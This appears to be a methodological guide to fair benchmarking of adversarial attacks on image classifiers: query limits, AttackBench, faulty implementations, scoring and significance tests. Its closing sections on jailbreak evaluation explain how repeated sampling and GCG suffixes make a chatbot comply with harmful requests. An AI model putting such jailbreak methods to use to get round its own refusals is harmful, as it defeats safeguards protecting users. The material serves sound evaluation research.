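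For ℓ0, the list might contain σ-zero and a sparse version of PGD, along with Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients. Sparse-RS is usually weaker, but the results in *σ-zero* show why it is worth including. On one CIFAR-10 classifier with a budget of 100 colour values, σ-zero's success rate over all test images was 98.53%, compared with 63.26% for Sparse-RS. But on one MNIST classifier with a budget of 24 pixels, Sparse-RS was slightly ahead, at 98.92% against 98.11%.

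## Running the attacks under equal conditions

Sparse-RS and σ-zero are both candidates for an ℓ0 comparison, but giving them the same number of iterations would be unfair. Over 1,000 iterations, σ-zero makes 2,000 queries because each iteration needs a forward and a backward pass, while Sparse-RS makes 1,000 because it uses only forward passes. The experiments in the *σ-zero* paper therefore gave Sparse-RS twice as many iterations. A pilot comparison also needs to keep everything else that could affect the results the same for each attack: the classifier and its preprocessing, the inputs, the threat model, the limit on computation, and the effort spent tuning.

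### The classifier, the inputs and the threat model

Every attack should target the same trained classifier, set to prediction mode rather than training mode. Preprocessing is easier to get wrong. Many image classifiers first subtract a mean from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation. If an attack works on the image after this step, its ε is in different units. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a change of 8/255 after the division is a change of 2/255 in the original pixel, so the attack can change each pixel by only a quarter of the intended amount. The simplest remedy is to make preprocessing the first layer of the classifier, so that every attack works on pixels between 0 and 1.

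The attacks also need to run on the same images, because two random samples of 200 images can easily give robust accuracies five points apart under the same attack. AttackBench labels each image with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its content, so results for the same image can be matched even if two attacks process the images in a different order. Cinà and colleagues explain that the hashes also let later users confirm they have the right images without anyone redistributing them, which might breach a licence.

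Two ℓ0 attacks with the same ε can still have different budgets if one counts changed pixels and the other counts changed colour values. Each pixel of a colour photograph has three colour values, so a budget of 24 pixels allows up to 72 changed values. In the *σ-zero* experiments, every attack was set to change colour values separately.

Evaluators disagree on whether all attacks should also start from the same point. *HO-FMN*, which compares a tuned version of FMN with Auto-PGD (APGD), starts every attack from the unchanged image so that none gains from a lucky random start. This is sensible for comparing update rules. But random starts are part of some attacks, so an evaluator choosing an attack for real use should keep them and count the computation they add.

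### Why equal iterations are not equal cost

The amount of work per iteration can differ greatly between attacks. FMN makes two queries per iteration. A restart repeats the whole run, so five restarts of 100 iterations take as much work as one run of 500. Each value of the constant c tried in the Carlini-Wagner attack requires another run.

Some implementations also waste queries. Several attacks need the gradient of the difference between two logits, z_i − z_y, which can be computed in one backward pass. Cinà and colleagues found implementations of FAB and Carlini-Wagner that compute the gradients of z_i and z_y separately and subtract them. The result is the same, but each iteration takes one forward and two backward passes. With a limit of 2,000 queries, such an attack would complete 666 iterations instead of 1,000.

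Counting queries puts all these costs in one unit. The count does not depend on the hardware, and an evaluator can take it from outside the attack, without reading its code. It still leaves out some costs, as measurements from *σ-zero* show. Each attack ran for up to 1,000 iterations on an undefended ImageNet classifier. EAD is an ℓ1 attack, and VFGA adds random noise to selected input values:

| Attack | Queries per image | Seconds per image | Peak graphics memory |
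|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 2,690 | 4.13 | 0.46 GB |
| VFGA | 1,080 | 1.22 | over 40 GB |
| FMN | 2,000 | 0.73 | 0.66 GB |
| Brendel & Bethge, given a misclassified start | 2,010 | 231.67 | 0.72 GB |
| σ-zero | 2,000 | 1.18 | 0.84 GB |

The Brendel & Bethge attack made almost as many queries as FMN but took 317 times as long, because it does lengthy calculations between queries. VFGA made the fewest queries, since it stops early when it succeeds, but it ran out of memory on a 40 GB graphics card and had to run again in smaller batches.

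Running time also depends on the code. On an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier under ℓ∞, AttackBench ran PGD from both the FoolBox and AdvLib libraries. Both versions made 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes, but FoolBox's took 727 seconds and AdvLib's took 261. Much of this gap probably comes from how the libraries handle batches. AttackBench's procedure requires a different ε for each image, and AdvLib was the only library whose fixed-budget attacks allowed this within a batch. In a separate CIFAR-10 test with one image at a time, the five best ℓ∞ attacks, from several libraries, each took 9 to 12 seconds.

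An evaluator should set the limit in queries but also record time and memory, because an attack that performs best within that limit may still be too slow for the main evaluation.

### How AttackBench enforces the limit

AttackBench is the largest attempt so far to run attacks under equal conditions. Cinà and colleagues collected 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks from six public libraries and, where available, the inventors' own code, counting a version once for each norm it supports. The targets were five CIFAR-10 classifiers, tested on the full test set of 10,000 images, and four ImageNet classifiers, tested on 5,000 images. Each set included one undefended classifier, and one of the CIFAR-10 classifiers had a defence that obscures gradients. The paper reports 815 experiments, but the runs it lists add up to 650, with all 102 implementations run on the CIFAR-10 classifiers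 and 35 on the ImageNet ones.

Each attack could make at most 2,000 queries per image. To enforce this limit without changing the attack's code, AttackBench puts the classifier inside a wrapper that counts every forward and backward pass. Once an image reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct class on each forward pass and a gradient of zero on each backward pass, so the attack can keep running but makes no further progress. The wrapper counts each image separately because images in one batch may reach the limit at different times.

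This kind of cut-off can be unfair to an attack that plans its whole run in advance. An attack that gradually shrinks its steps over 5,000 iterations will still be taking large steps when the wrapper stops it after 1,000. The evaluator should set the number of iterations to fit the limit and keep the cut-off as a safeguard. Cinà and colleagues did this for Carlini-Wagner, where most implementations default to 10,000 steps and several runs. They shortened the attack so that the search for c also fitted within 2,000 queries.

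The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example that the attack finds at any point. Many implementations return only the last image they tried, which may be worse. For example, a minimum-norm attack moves back and forth across the decision boundary, so it might find an adversarial example at distance 0.21 after 700 iterations but end at iteration 1,000 on an image that the classifier gets right. Returning only the last image would record that run as a failure. The main evaluation must also save the best example, or the chosen attack will do worse there than in the pilot.

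### Letting fixed-budget attacks compete with minimum-norm attacks

AttackBench compares attacks by the smallest change they find for each image. Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD do not minimize the change, so Cinà and colleagues ran each one up to ten times per image with different budgets ε. Under ℓ∞, the search starts at ε = 1/255. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one value that fails and one that succeeds, then repeatedly tries the midpoint.

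Suppose an attack can break a certain image only if ε is at least 5.3/255. In units of 1/255, the search tries 1, 2 and 4, which fail, and then 8, which succeeds. It then tries the midpoints 6 (success), 5 (failure), 5.5 (success), 5.25 (failure), 5.375 (success) and 5.3125 (success). After ten runs, its estimate of the smallest workable ε is 5.3125, which is only 0.0125 too high.

The ten runs share the limit of 2,000 queries, so each gets about 200 queries, enough for 100 iterations. Fixed-budget attacks did well even though this limit could put them at a disadvantage. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, they took the first four places, with the targeted and untargeted versions of APGD almost level at the top.

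The search takes time. In *HO-FMN*, a five-step binary search with APGD took about 20 seconds to produce what FMN produced in about 5, excluding the time spent tuning FMN. The search is unnecessary if the main evaluation will use only one ε. The evaluator can then give each fixed-budget attack the full query limit at that ε and stop each minimum-norm attack as soon as it finds an error within the budget. Stopping early cut σ-zero's average from 2,000 queries to about 650 on one CIFAR-10 classifier, with a budget of 24 colour values.

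### The same attack in different code

AttackBench gives each attack an optimality score, which measures how close it comes to the best result in the pool. An attack scores 100% if it matches that result on every image. Two versions of the same attack should get nearly the same score, but often they did not.

The widest gap on CIFAR-10 was under ℓ1, where APGD scored 90.9% in its original implementation and about 26% in another library, ART. Cinà and colleagues inspected the code and traced the drop to the number of random starts, five in ART and one in the original. If each start runs for 100 iterations, five starts can use 1,000 queries on a single ε. The query limit then allows only two values of ε, instead of ten with one start, and the search ends before it reaches the small values.

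This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete, since the paper does not report a rerun with the setting corrected. The paper also labels the inventors' version APGD-ℓ1, a variant designed for that norm, and the ART version simply APGD, so the two may differ in more than the restarts. Under ℓ2 on the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, ART's APGD was nearly as strong as the original, scoring 95.8% against 97.9%. An evaluator therefore needs to test the exact combination of attack, library and norm rather than rely on a library's general reputation.

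On ImageNet, the inventors' version of APGD scored worse than AdvLib's, with 36.2% against 95.9% under ℓ2 and 39.1% against 97% under ℓ∞. The inventors' version used cross-entropy loss by default and AdvLib's used DLR. Cinà and colleagues noted the different losses but did not test whether they caused the gap. On CIFAR-10, the two versions scored about the same under ℓ2 on most of the classifiers. The paper is inconsistent about the ℓ2 result on ImageNet, because its table of the best attacks lists the two versions as performing similarly. The ℓ∞ gap is the safer example because the paper does not contradict it.

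The original Brendel & Bethge code crashes unless every image in the batch has a misclassified starting point, and FoolBox's ℓ0 version of FMN can crash during its projection step. A silent failure is more dangerous than a crash. In batches of 128, APGD from the TorchAttacks library made one forward pass and no backward passes on the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. It cannot have changed any images, so its 5.2% success rate must come from images that the classifier already got wrong. When Cinà and colleagues ran the same code one image at a time, it was among the best ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10.

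The failed run is still listed with an optimality of 66%, although by the paper's definition an attack that never succeeds should score zero. An evaluator would have to check the pass count or the success rate to notice the problem.

### Default or tuned settings

AttackBench used each implementation's default settings, apart from the changes needed to fit the query limit. This takes little effort, is reproducible, and measures what a user who downloads the code will get. But it favours attacks whose defaults suit the classifier, and attacks such as APGD that adjust themselves. An attack may therefore score low only because its implementation uses a poor default loss.

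Tuning removes some of that bad luck but favours attacks that have many settings or that the evaluator knows well. *HO-FMN*, for example, tunes 12 configurations of FMN, which combine three losses, three optimisers and two ways of reducing the step size. There are only 12 because two of the optimisers need no separate step-size rule. For each configuration, it runs 32 trials with different settings, the first eight spread evenly over the possible settings. A statistical model then predicts the median size of the change from the settings, and each new trial uses settings whose predicted median is an improvement or whose prediction is still uncertain. *HO-FMN* then tests the three configurations with the smallest medians on 1,000 other images.

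Tuned FMN beat the better of two APGD versions on seven of nine CIFAR-10 classifiers and all three ImageNet ones. A configuration close to the original FMN, but with DLR loss, was the best on six of the nine. These results are good evidence that FMN's default settings limited its performance, but weaker evidence that FMN is the better attack, because FMN had 384 tuning runs per classifier while APGD had only a choice between two losses.

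Those runs take a lot of time and queries. One run of 200 steps on 128 images took 7.5 seconds, and the 32 trials for one configuration took 263 seconds, so all 12 configurations would take about 53 minutes. They would use about 19.7 million queries (12 configurations × 32 trials × 128 images × 400 queries per image), nearly as many as the 20 million needed to attack the entire CIFAR-10 test set at 2,000 queries per image.

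A pilot has to tune with far fewer queries. It is fairest to give each attack the same number of tuning queries, counted with the same wrapper as in the comparison itself. Giving each attack the same number of trials would not be enough, because one attack may use several times as many queries per trial as another. Eight trials on 50 images, at 1,000 queries per image, use 400,000 queries per attack. For ten attacks, that is 4 million, as many as running all ten on 200 images at 2,000 queries per image.

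One of the eight trials should use the default settings, so that tuning cannot make an attack worse on the tuning images. The other trials should vary the settings most likely to matter, such as the loss and the step size. If an attack has nothing to tune, its trials can compare different numbers of restarts, as long as every option stays within the query limit.

The tuning images must be separate from the images used to compare the attacks. The best of eight results on 50 images is partly luck, and an attack with more settings has more chances of a lucky result. Any adversarial example found during tuning is still valid, so the evaluator can keep it for the final estimate of robust accuracy but should not count it towards the ranking.

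### Checks before trusting an implementation

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises practitioners to audit an attack's code before using it. A few short tests catch most of the faults described above, and the evaluator should run them before the comparison starts.

The most informative test is to reproduce a published result with the same classifier, ε and settings. The target could be Croce and Hein's 44.75% for APGD with cross-entropy on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with PGD. The evaluator should use the full test set if possible, because sampling 1,000 random images can by itself move a figure near 45% by about three points in either direction. If the attack's original code is available, running both versions on the same images gives a sharper comparison, because it shows which images only one version succeeds on. Repeating the run with a batch size of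 one is also worthwhile, as this would have revealed the TorchAttacks failure.

Another test removes the limit on how much the attack can change an image. With an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the attack can turn any image into any other, so it should succeed on nearly every image. If it doesn't, the code may be faulty or the classifier's gradients may be useless. Running the attack on an ordinary undefended classifier helps to tell which, since a failure there points to the code. A weak attack can still pass this test. ART's version of APGD under ℓ1 broke 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 images when the size of the change did not matter, yet it was one of the weakest attacks in the benchmark.

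Finally, the evaluator should check the adversarial examples themselves instead of relying on the attack's own count of successes. Cinà, Rony and Pintor report on the AttackBench website that some attacks returned incorrect results. For each example, the evaluator recomputes the size of the change in the original pixels, confirms that every pixel is between 0 and 1, and runs the classifier again without the wrapper. An example that fails any of these tests, beyond a small allowance for rounding, counts as a failed attack. Unexpectedly small changes can also indicate a mistake. PGD under ℓ∞ normally pushes many pixels to the edge of the budget, so if no pixel in any image has moved by more than 2/255 when ε is 8/255, the attack is probably measuring ε after preprocessing.

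## Scoring the attacks and judging the differences

Once the implementations have passed these checks, the pilot comparison produces a table with one row per image and one column per attack. Each entry records whether the attack succeeded at a fixed ε or, for a minimum-norm attack, the size of the smallest change it found. The evaluator must use this table to rank the attacks and then judge how much of the ranking would hold on other images.

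### Measures that can disagree

The simplest measure is the attack success rate at the ε in the threat model. Others are the median smallest change, the whole robustness curve, and an optimality score that reduces the curve to one number. They can rank the same two attacks differently. In this constructed example, attacks P and Q find the following changes on five images, all of which the classifier gets right at the start:

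| Attack | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

| Measure over all five images | P | Q | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate at ε = 0.2 | 40% | 0% | P |
| Success rate at ε = 0.6 | 60% | 100% | Q |
| Median smallest change | 0.5 | 0.4 | Q |
| Optimality score | 0.85 | 0.69 | P |

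If the main evaluation will use one ε, the success rate at that ε is the natural measure. But it separates attacks poorly when ε is very large or very small, and they all tie if every attack breaks every image or none breaks any. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) therefore chose a different ε for each classifier in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, which introduced the Brendel & Bethge attack. They aimed for the best attack to leave about 50% accuracy, but hit this target only roughly, with the best attack leaving between 31.2% and 69.5% in their untargeted ℓ∞ tests. A pilot can use a smaller ε when every attack brings accuracy close to zero at the required one, but the resulting ranking is only supporting evidence. The order can change with ε, as when P leads at 0.2 and Q leads at 0.6.

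The median smallest change is the budget at which the attack has broken half of the images. It doesn't depend on how far the larger changes exceed it, so P's median would still be 0.5 if it needed changes of 9 on the last two images. An attack that breaks fewer than half of the images has no median. This happened to SparseFool, an attack that tries to change few pixels, in the targeted tests by Brendel and colleagues.

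The robustness curve keeps all this information. It shows where the curves of two attacks cross and whether an attack stops making progress as ε grows. Such a plateau usually indicates a fault or useless gradients rather than a robust classifier. However, ten overlapping curves do not give a ranking.

### The optimality score

AttackBench's optimality score compares an attack's curve with the pool's worst-case curve, called the attack frontier, which uses the smallest change found for each image. Let c be the classifier's accuracy on unchanged images and ε₀ the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. The score uses the areas under the two curves between 0 and ε₀:

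**optimality = (c·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (c·ε₀ − area under the frontier)**

The product c·ε₀ is the area that would be under the curve if the attack never succeeded within ε₀. The numerator is how much the attack reduces that area, and the denominator is how much the pool's best results (the frontier) reduce it. If c = 0.9, ε₀ = 1, and the areas are 0.40 for the attack and 0.30 for the frontier, the score is (0.9 − 0.40) / (0.9 − 0.30) = 0.83.

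An implementation of the score should use the clean accuracy c, although the AttackBench paper prints the formula with the accuracy at ε₀ in its place. The paper's surrounding text describes clean accuracy, and Scionis and colleagues print the formula with clean accuracy.

The area under an attack's curve can be computed without drawing the curve. It equals the average change the attack needed, counting any change above ε₀ as ε₀ and any image the classifier already got wrong as zero. For P and Q, the frontier's changes are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so ε₀ is 0.6 and the frontier's area is 0.34. P's last two changes count as 0.6 each, which gives an area of 0.38 and a score of 0.22/0.26 = 0.85. Q's area is 0.42 and its score is 0.69.

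An attack can have a high success rate without a limit on ε and still be weak, as with ART's version of APGD under ℓ1. In AttackBench, the ℓ0 version of the PDPGD attack succeeded on 99.5% of CIFAR-10 images. Its optimality was only 39.3%, compared with 98.4% for σ-zero, because it had to change far more pixels.

### What the score is relative to

Suppose the evaluator adds a third attack, R, which finds a change half the size of the frontier's on each of the five images. The frontier becomes 0.05, 0.05, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, and ε₀ drops to 0.3. P's score falls from 0.85 to 0.62. Q's falls from 0.69 to 0, although Q still succeeds on all five images with the same changes as before.

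Before R joined the pool, the combination of P and Q scored exactly 1 because together they formed the frontier, even though errors existed at half the distance. A score of 1 therefore means only that nothing else in the pool did better. Scionis and colleagues, who use the same score, list this among the limits of their work. Their pool contains only white-box attacks that follow gradients, so they warn that it does not faithfully evaluate classifiers that obscure their gradients. On such a classifier, every attack could fail for the same reason while the best of them still scored close to 1.

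The score also depends heavily on the hardest image, because that image alone determines ε₀. If both P and Q needed a change of 3.0 on image 5, ε₀ would be 3.0 and the scores would rise to 0.95 for P and 0.96 for Q. Q would now lead because P's weak result on image 4, which the old limit of 0.6 partly hid, would count in full. Evaluators who use the score should report ε₀ with it and check whether a few extreme images set the scale.

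If the main evaluation will use a single ε, the evaluator should rank attacks by robust accuracy at that ε, because the optimality score can give a different ranking. Scionis and colleagues compared their own combinations of attacks with AutoAttack on 13 classifiers that they had not used to build the combinations. Under ℓ∞, with 12,000 queries per image, their combinations matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on ten classifiers, but matched or beat its robust accuracy at the standard ε on only five. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, their combination had the higher optimality, 99.63% against 99.46%, but left robust accuracy at 66.7%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 66.5%. AutoAttack's optimality is approximate because Scionis and colleagues estimated its curve by joining results at ten values of ε with straight lines. The optimality score is more useful when the evaluator intends to report the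 whole curve.

### Three attacks on 200 images

Ranking attacks one at a time can also hide how they work together. Take a constructed pilot with 200 images that the classifier gets right before any attack, and three attacks at the same ε:

| Attacks | Images broken | Robust accuracy on these 200 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 55% |
| B | 84 | 58% |
| C | 60 | 70% |
| A and B | 94 | 53% |
| A and C | 106 | 47% |
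| A, B and C | 108 | 46% |

These percentages leave out images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. If clean accuracy is 90%, a robust accuracy of 46% on the correctly classified images corresponds to about 41% on the whole test set.

A is the strongest attack, B is close behind, and C is the weakest. An evaluator with enough queries for only two attacks would still break more images with A and C than with A and B, because C breaks 16 images that A misses, while B breaks only four. Running B after A and C breaks just two more images.

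This pattern would arise if A and B were two versions of PGD and C used no gradients. The three attacks' success rates cannot reveal the pattern, because they do not show which images each attack succeeded on. Finding it requires the result for every image, which is one reason to save the full table rather than just the totals.

### Whether a lead would hold on other images

A exposed more errors than B on these 200 images, regardless of what a statistical test shows. A test helps the evaluator judge whether A would also expose more errors on images outside the pilot.

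McNemar's test answers this by looking only at the images on which the two attacks differ:

| Outcome | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Both attacks break the image | 80 | 44 |
| Only A breaks it | 10 | 46 |
| Only the other attack breaks it | 4 | 16 |
| Neither breaks it | 106 | 94 |

The 186 images on which A and B agree don't help determine which attack is stronger. If the attacks were equally strong, each of the other 14 images would be as likely to favour B as A, like 14 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of four or fewer heads in 14 tosses is 1,471/16,384, or 9.0%. Doubling it to allow for an equally large lead in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.18. Equally strong attacks would therefore produce a split at least this uneven in about one pilot in six, so A's lead over B could easily be luck. The difference between A and C is clear, with a split of 46 to 16 and p ≈ 0.0002.

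The same test can compare B and C as partners for A. Of the images that A misses, C alone breaks 14, B alone breaks two, and both break another two. The split of 14 to two gives p ≈ 0.004, so the pilot supports choosing C over B as A's partner much more firmly than it supports choosing A over B.

This calculation is the exact version of the test. According to *The aggregation paradox for statistical rankings and nonparametric tests*, the usual convention is to use it when the attacks differ on fewer than about 20 images and to use a chi-square approximation otherwise. The exact version tends to be too cautious. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared the false-alarm rates of several versions and their power to detect real differences. They favour a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. For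 A and B, it gives p ≈ 0.12, so the conclusion stays the same.

### Why overlapping intervals mislead

A confidence interval for each success rate shows how far that rate might lie from the attack's success rate on the wider population of images. The Wilson interval is a good choice for a small pilot. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), which tests defences for AI agents on 70 attack tasks at a time, uses it because it stays between 0 and 1 and remains reliable for small samples with rates near 0 or 1. If an attack breaks none of 50 images, the textbook formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the rate were known exactly, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 7%.

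For attack A, which broke 90 of 200 images, the 95% Wilson interval is about 38% to 52%. B's is about 35% to 49%. Overlap between the intervals is a poor test of whether the attacks differ when both ran on the same images. Suppose B had broken only 80 images, all of which A also broke. The intervals, 38% to 52% and 33% to 47%, would still overlap a good deal, but the attacks would differ on ten images, all broken only by A, which gives p ≈ 0.002.

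Pairing helps because most of the chance variation in a sample affects both attacks. A batch of unusually easy images raises both success rates and leaves the difference almost unchanged. In the original example, A's success rate is 3 percentage points higher than B's, and a paired 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.6 to 6.6 points. If each attack had run on its own 200 images with the same success rates, the interval would have been about −6.7 to 12.7 points. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses McNemar's test for this reason when comparing ten models on the same prompts.

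*ARMOR++* (2026) compares attacks on detectors of fake images. When results for individual images are missing, it reports only whether the intervals overlap and does not treat the comparison as formally tested. It also gives differences in percentage points first, with relative changes only alongside them. In a pilot of 200 images, a rise in success from 2% to 4% doubles the rate but adds only four successful attacks.

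Testing many pairs raises the chance that at least one difference looks real by chance alone. Ten attacks form 45 pairs. The study of safety guardrails applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. For 45 pairs, this requires p below 0.0011. An attack that breaks every image another attack breaks would then have to break at least 11 more to count as stronger. Holm's version, which *ARMOR++* uses, is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

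However, an evaluator does not always need a significant difference to choose an attack. If the true difference between A and B is at most three points, choosing the weaker one overstates robust accuracy by at most three points. The evaluator has to use the pilot to rule out large mistakes, such as choosing C alone, but can treat near-ties as ties.

### How many images and how many seeds

Very small pilots give imprecise estimates. *Auto-ART* (2026), a tool for automated robustness testing, detected gradient masking in 11 of 12 configurations known to have it, but the reported 95% interval for this detection rate runs from 64% to 100%. The study of guardrails used 1,445 prompts, which gave a margin of about 2.6 points either way for rates near 50%. With 200 images, the margin is about 7 points.

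The number of images needed depends on the size of difference that matters and on how often the attacks disagree. Suppose A alone breaks 5% of all images and B alone breaks 2%, as in the example. A pilot that runs both attacks on the same images would need a little over 600 to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 0.05 threshold. If the attacks ran on separate images, each would need about 4,300. For a gap as wide as the one between A and C, 200 paired images are more than enough.

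Many attacks also use random starting points or random search steps, so their results can vary between runs. The evaluator can measure this variation by running each attack with several seeds, the numbers that initialise its random choices. If A's count ranges from 84 to 95 across seeds, a lead of six images in one run is weak evidence that one attack is stronger.

Running an attack with extra seeds does not add images to the sample. *ARMOR++* ran each method with three seeds on up to 713 images, recorded for each image the outcome that at least two of the three runs shared, and computed the Wilson interval over the number of images, not three times that number. It reported the variation between seeds separately. In the constructed pilot, treating three runs on 200 images as 600 independent results would shrink A's margin of error from about 7 points to 4 without adding evidence about other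 images.

A majority vote across the three seeds shows what a typical run achieves, but it can overestimate robustness. If only one seed finds a valid adversarial example, the vote records the image as a survivor even though it is not robust. The evaluator should include such successes in the per-example worst case. For the ranking, the three runs count as restarts within the attack's query limit.

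Repeating an attack can make it much stronger. Brendel and colleagues first ran their attack with eight settings and five repetitions per image. Using only one setting lowered its performance by about 4%. Also cutting the five repetitions to one brought the total loss to between 15% and 19%. PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack showed similar losses. On these classifiers, repeating a run helped more than trying other settings, although part of the gain came from the extra computation.

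### Why the winner looks better than it is

Statisticians usually distrust a result that someone picked as the best of many. Whether a pilot needs a correction for this selection depends on what the evaluator picks.

Taking the worst case over many attacks on the same images needs no correction for the number of attacks, provided the classifier is deterministic and the evaluator has verified each adversarial example. One success among 50 attacks with 100 restarts each still proves that the image is not robust. In the 200-image example, the 108 broken images are therefore certain errors.

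As a prediction for new images, the winner's success rate tends to be too high. An attack can come first partly because it is strong and partly because the sample happened to suit it, and the luck will not carry over. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes this effect, called the winner's curse, on language model leaderboards, where the top model's score tends to exceed its true performance. Among models with the same true performance, those near the top have inflated scores and those near the bottom have deflated ones. An attack that looks weak in a pilot may therefore be slightly better than it appears, which is a reason not to drop it over a narrow gap.

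*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the effect. It concerns systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best, but choosing among attacks has the same structure. On fresh data, the expected overstatement for the best of K candidates is:

**overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ_K**

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. The factor κ_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for ten candidates.

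If ten attacks each break 45% of images in the long run, h² is zero and the whole spread in their scores is luck. If each attack ran on its own 200 images, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and the winner would look about 5.4 points too strong. Running all ten on the same images removes most of this luck. If each pair disagreed on 7% of images, as A and B do, the luck specific to each attack would be about 1.3 points and the overstatement about 2 points. Real differences between the attacks would reduce the overstatement further, to about half a point if their true success rates had a standard deviation of 5 points.

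Selection also matters when the evaluator is considering only one new attack. Suppose the evaluator keeps an established attack unless the new one beats it in the pilot. If the new attack is truly 2 points weaker and the measured difference has a standard deviation of 2 points, the new attack will win about one pilot in six by luck. In those pilots, the measured difference will favor the new attack by about 3 points more than the true difference does, on average, according to the same paper's calculation for accepted candidates.

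The remedy is to use the pilot score only to choose the attack and to report the score from the main evaluation. Reusing the pilot images in the main evaluation changes the result little when they are a small part of it. If the chosen attack's score is 2 points too high on 200 of 10,000 images, the final score is 0.04 points too high.

Resampling is a quick way to see roughly how secure a ranking is. The evaluator draws 200 images with replacement from the pilot's 200, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and ranks the attacks again. After repeating this several thousand times, the evaluator can report how often each attack came first. *SOTA or Luck?* reports similar results for models as a matrix of rank probabilities. In the example, A would beat B in about 93% of resamples.

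### When repeated tries create false successes

The argument that a successful attack is a proof fails for a classifier with a random component. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) points out that it makes no sense to speak of a fixed set of adversarial examples for such a classifier.

Suppose such a classifier gets an image right 95% of the time, and an attack that has found nothing useful queries it 20 times. The chance that every answer is right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the attack has about a 64% chance of recording at least one success. With 200 queries, it would almost always record one. Counting any single error as a success would therefore rank attacks largely by how many queries they make.

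Whether these successes are false depends on the threat model. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) uses the same calculation to argue that randomness weakens a defence. An attacker who gets 20 tries and needs only one success really does have a 64% chance, while an attacker who gets one try has a 5% chance. The evaluator has to state how many tries the threat model allows and score every attack with that number.

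For an attacker with one try, the evaluator should separate the search from the scoring. The attack may query the classifier as often as its budget allows, but must then submit one image. The evaluator runs the classifier on that image with, say, 100 fresh random draws and records the share of wrong answers. Carlini and colleagues advise repeating each step of the attack over several random draws, to search for images that stay adversarial under new draws. They also recommend first fixing the randomness at a single value. An attack that fails even then has some other problem. Once the attack succeeds, the evaluator can restore the randomness gradually and should see the success rate fall.

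The same arithmetic applies when the decision about success is unreliable. Image datasets include the correct class for each image, so comparing two labels shows whether an attack succeeded. When a system produces text, a person or another model often has to judge whether the attack succeeded. If the judge wrongly reports success for 5% of harmless answers, 20 independent tries have a 64% chance of producing at least one recorded success even if none is real. The errors may not be independent, and a judge that always misreads the same few answers will produce fewer false successes than this, but the evaluator cannot know that without checking a sample of the judge's decisions.

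### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine these problems for jailbreaks, which are attacks that try to make a chatbot comply with a request it should refuse. They set two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of success rates meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the two rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and measurement validity requires that each rate accurately measures its quantity. Statistical significance cannot make up for failing either condition, because a larger sample reduces only sampling error.

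Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two methods on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot. The reported success rates were 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. For each request, Generation Exploitation sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings of the chatbot and kept the most promising of the 392. GCG optimised a string of characters for 500 steps, added it to the request and sampled one answer. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest counting GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its 500 steps succeeds. That would equalise the number of tries, though not necessarily the computation used.

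They then tested how much repetition alone could achieve. They used 100 harmful requests and two Llama 2 models, and sampled 49 answers to each request under each of the 49 settings. The average success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% except at the settings with the most randomness. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose steadily as the answers became more random.

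These results are compatible because the average success rate doesn't show how success is spread over requests. An average of 20% could mean that 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do, in which case 49 tries still break only 20%. It could also mean that every request succeeds one time in five, in which case 49 tries break practically all of them. More random settings raised many requests from almost no chance of success to a small one, which was enough for them to succeed over repeated tries.

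Repetition alone was a strong attack. In a further test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests from another study to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot 50 times each. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the original study reached 88% with about 50 tries, and many of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. Still, a new jailbreak scored on its best of many tries should at least beat plain repetition. Similarly, an image attack with 20 restarts should beat a simpler one that gets the same number of queries. Otherwise, its lead may come from the restarts.

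The choice of inputs can also distort the measurement. The 160 requests were supposed to violate the usage policies of AI companies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues found that one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Like images that the classifier already gets wrong, such requests raise the success rate of every attack, and they make weak attacks look closer to strong ones.

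Errors by the judge can create a difference where none exists. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. The expected measured rate is:

**measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)**

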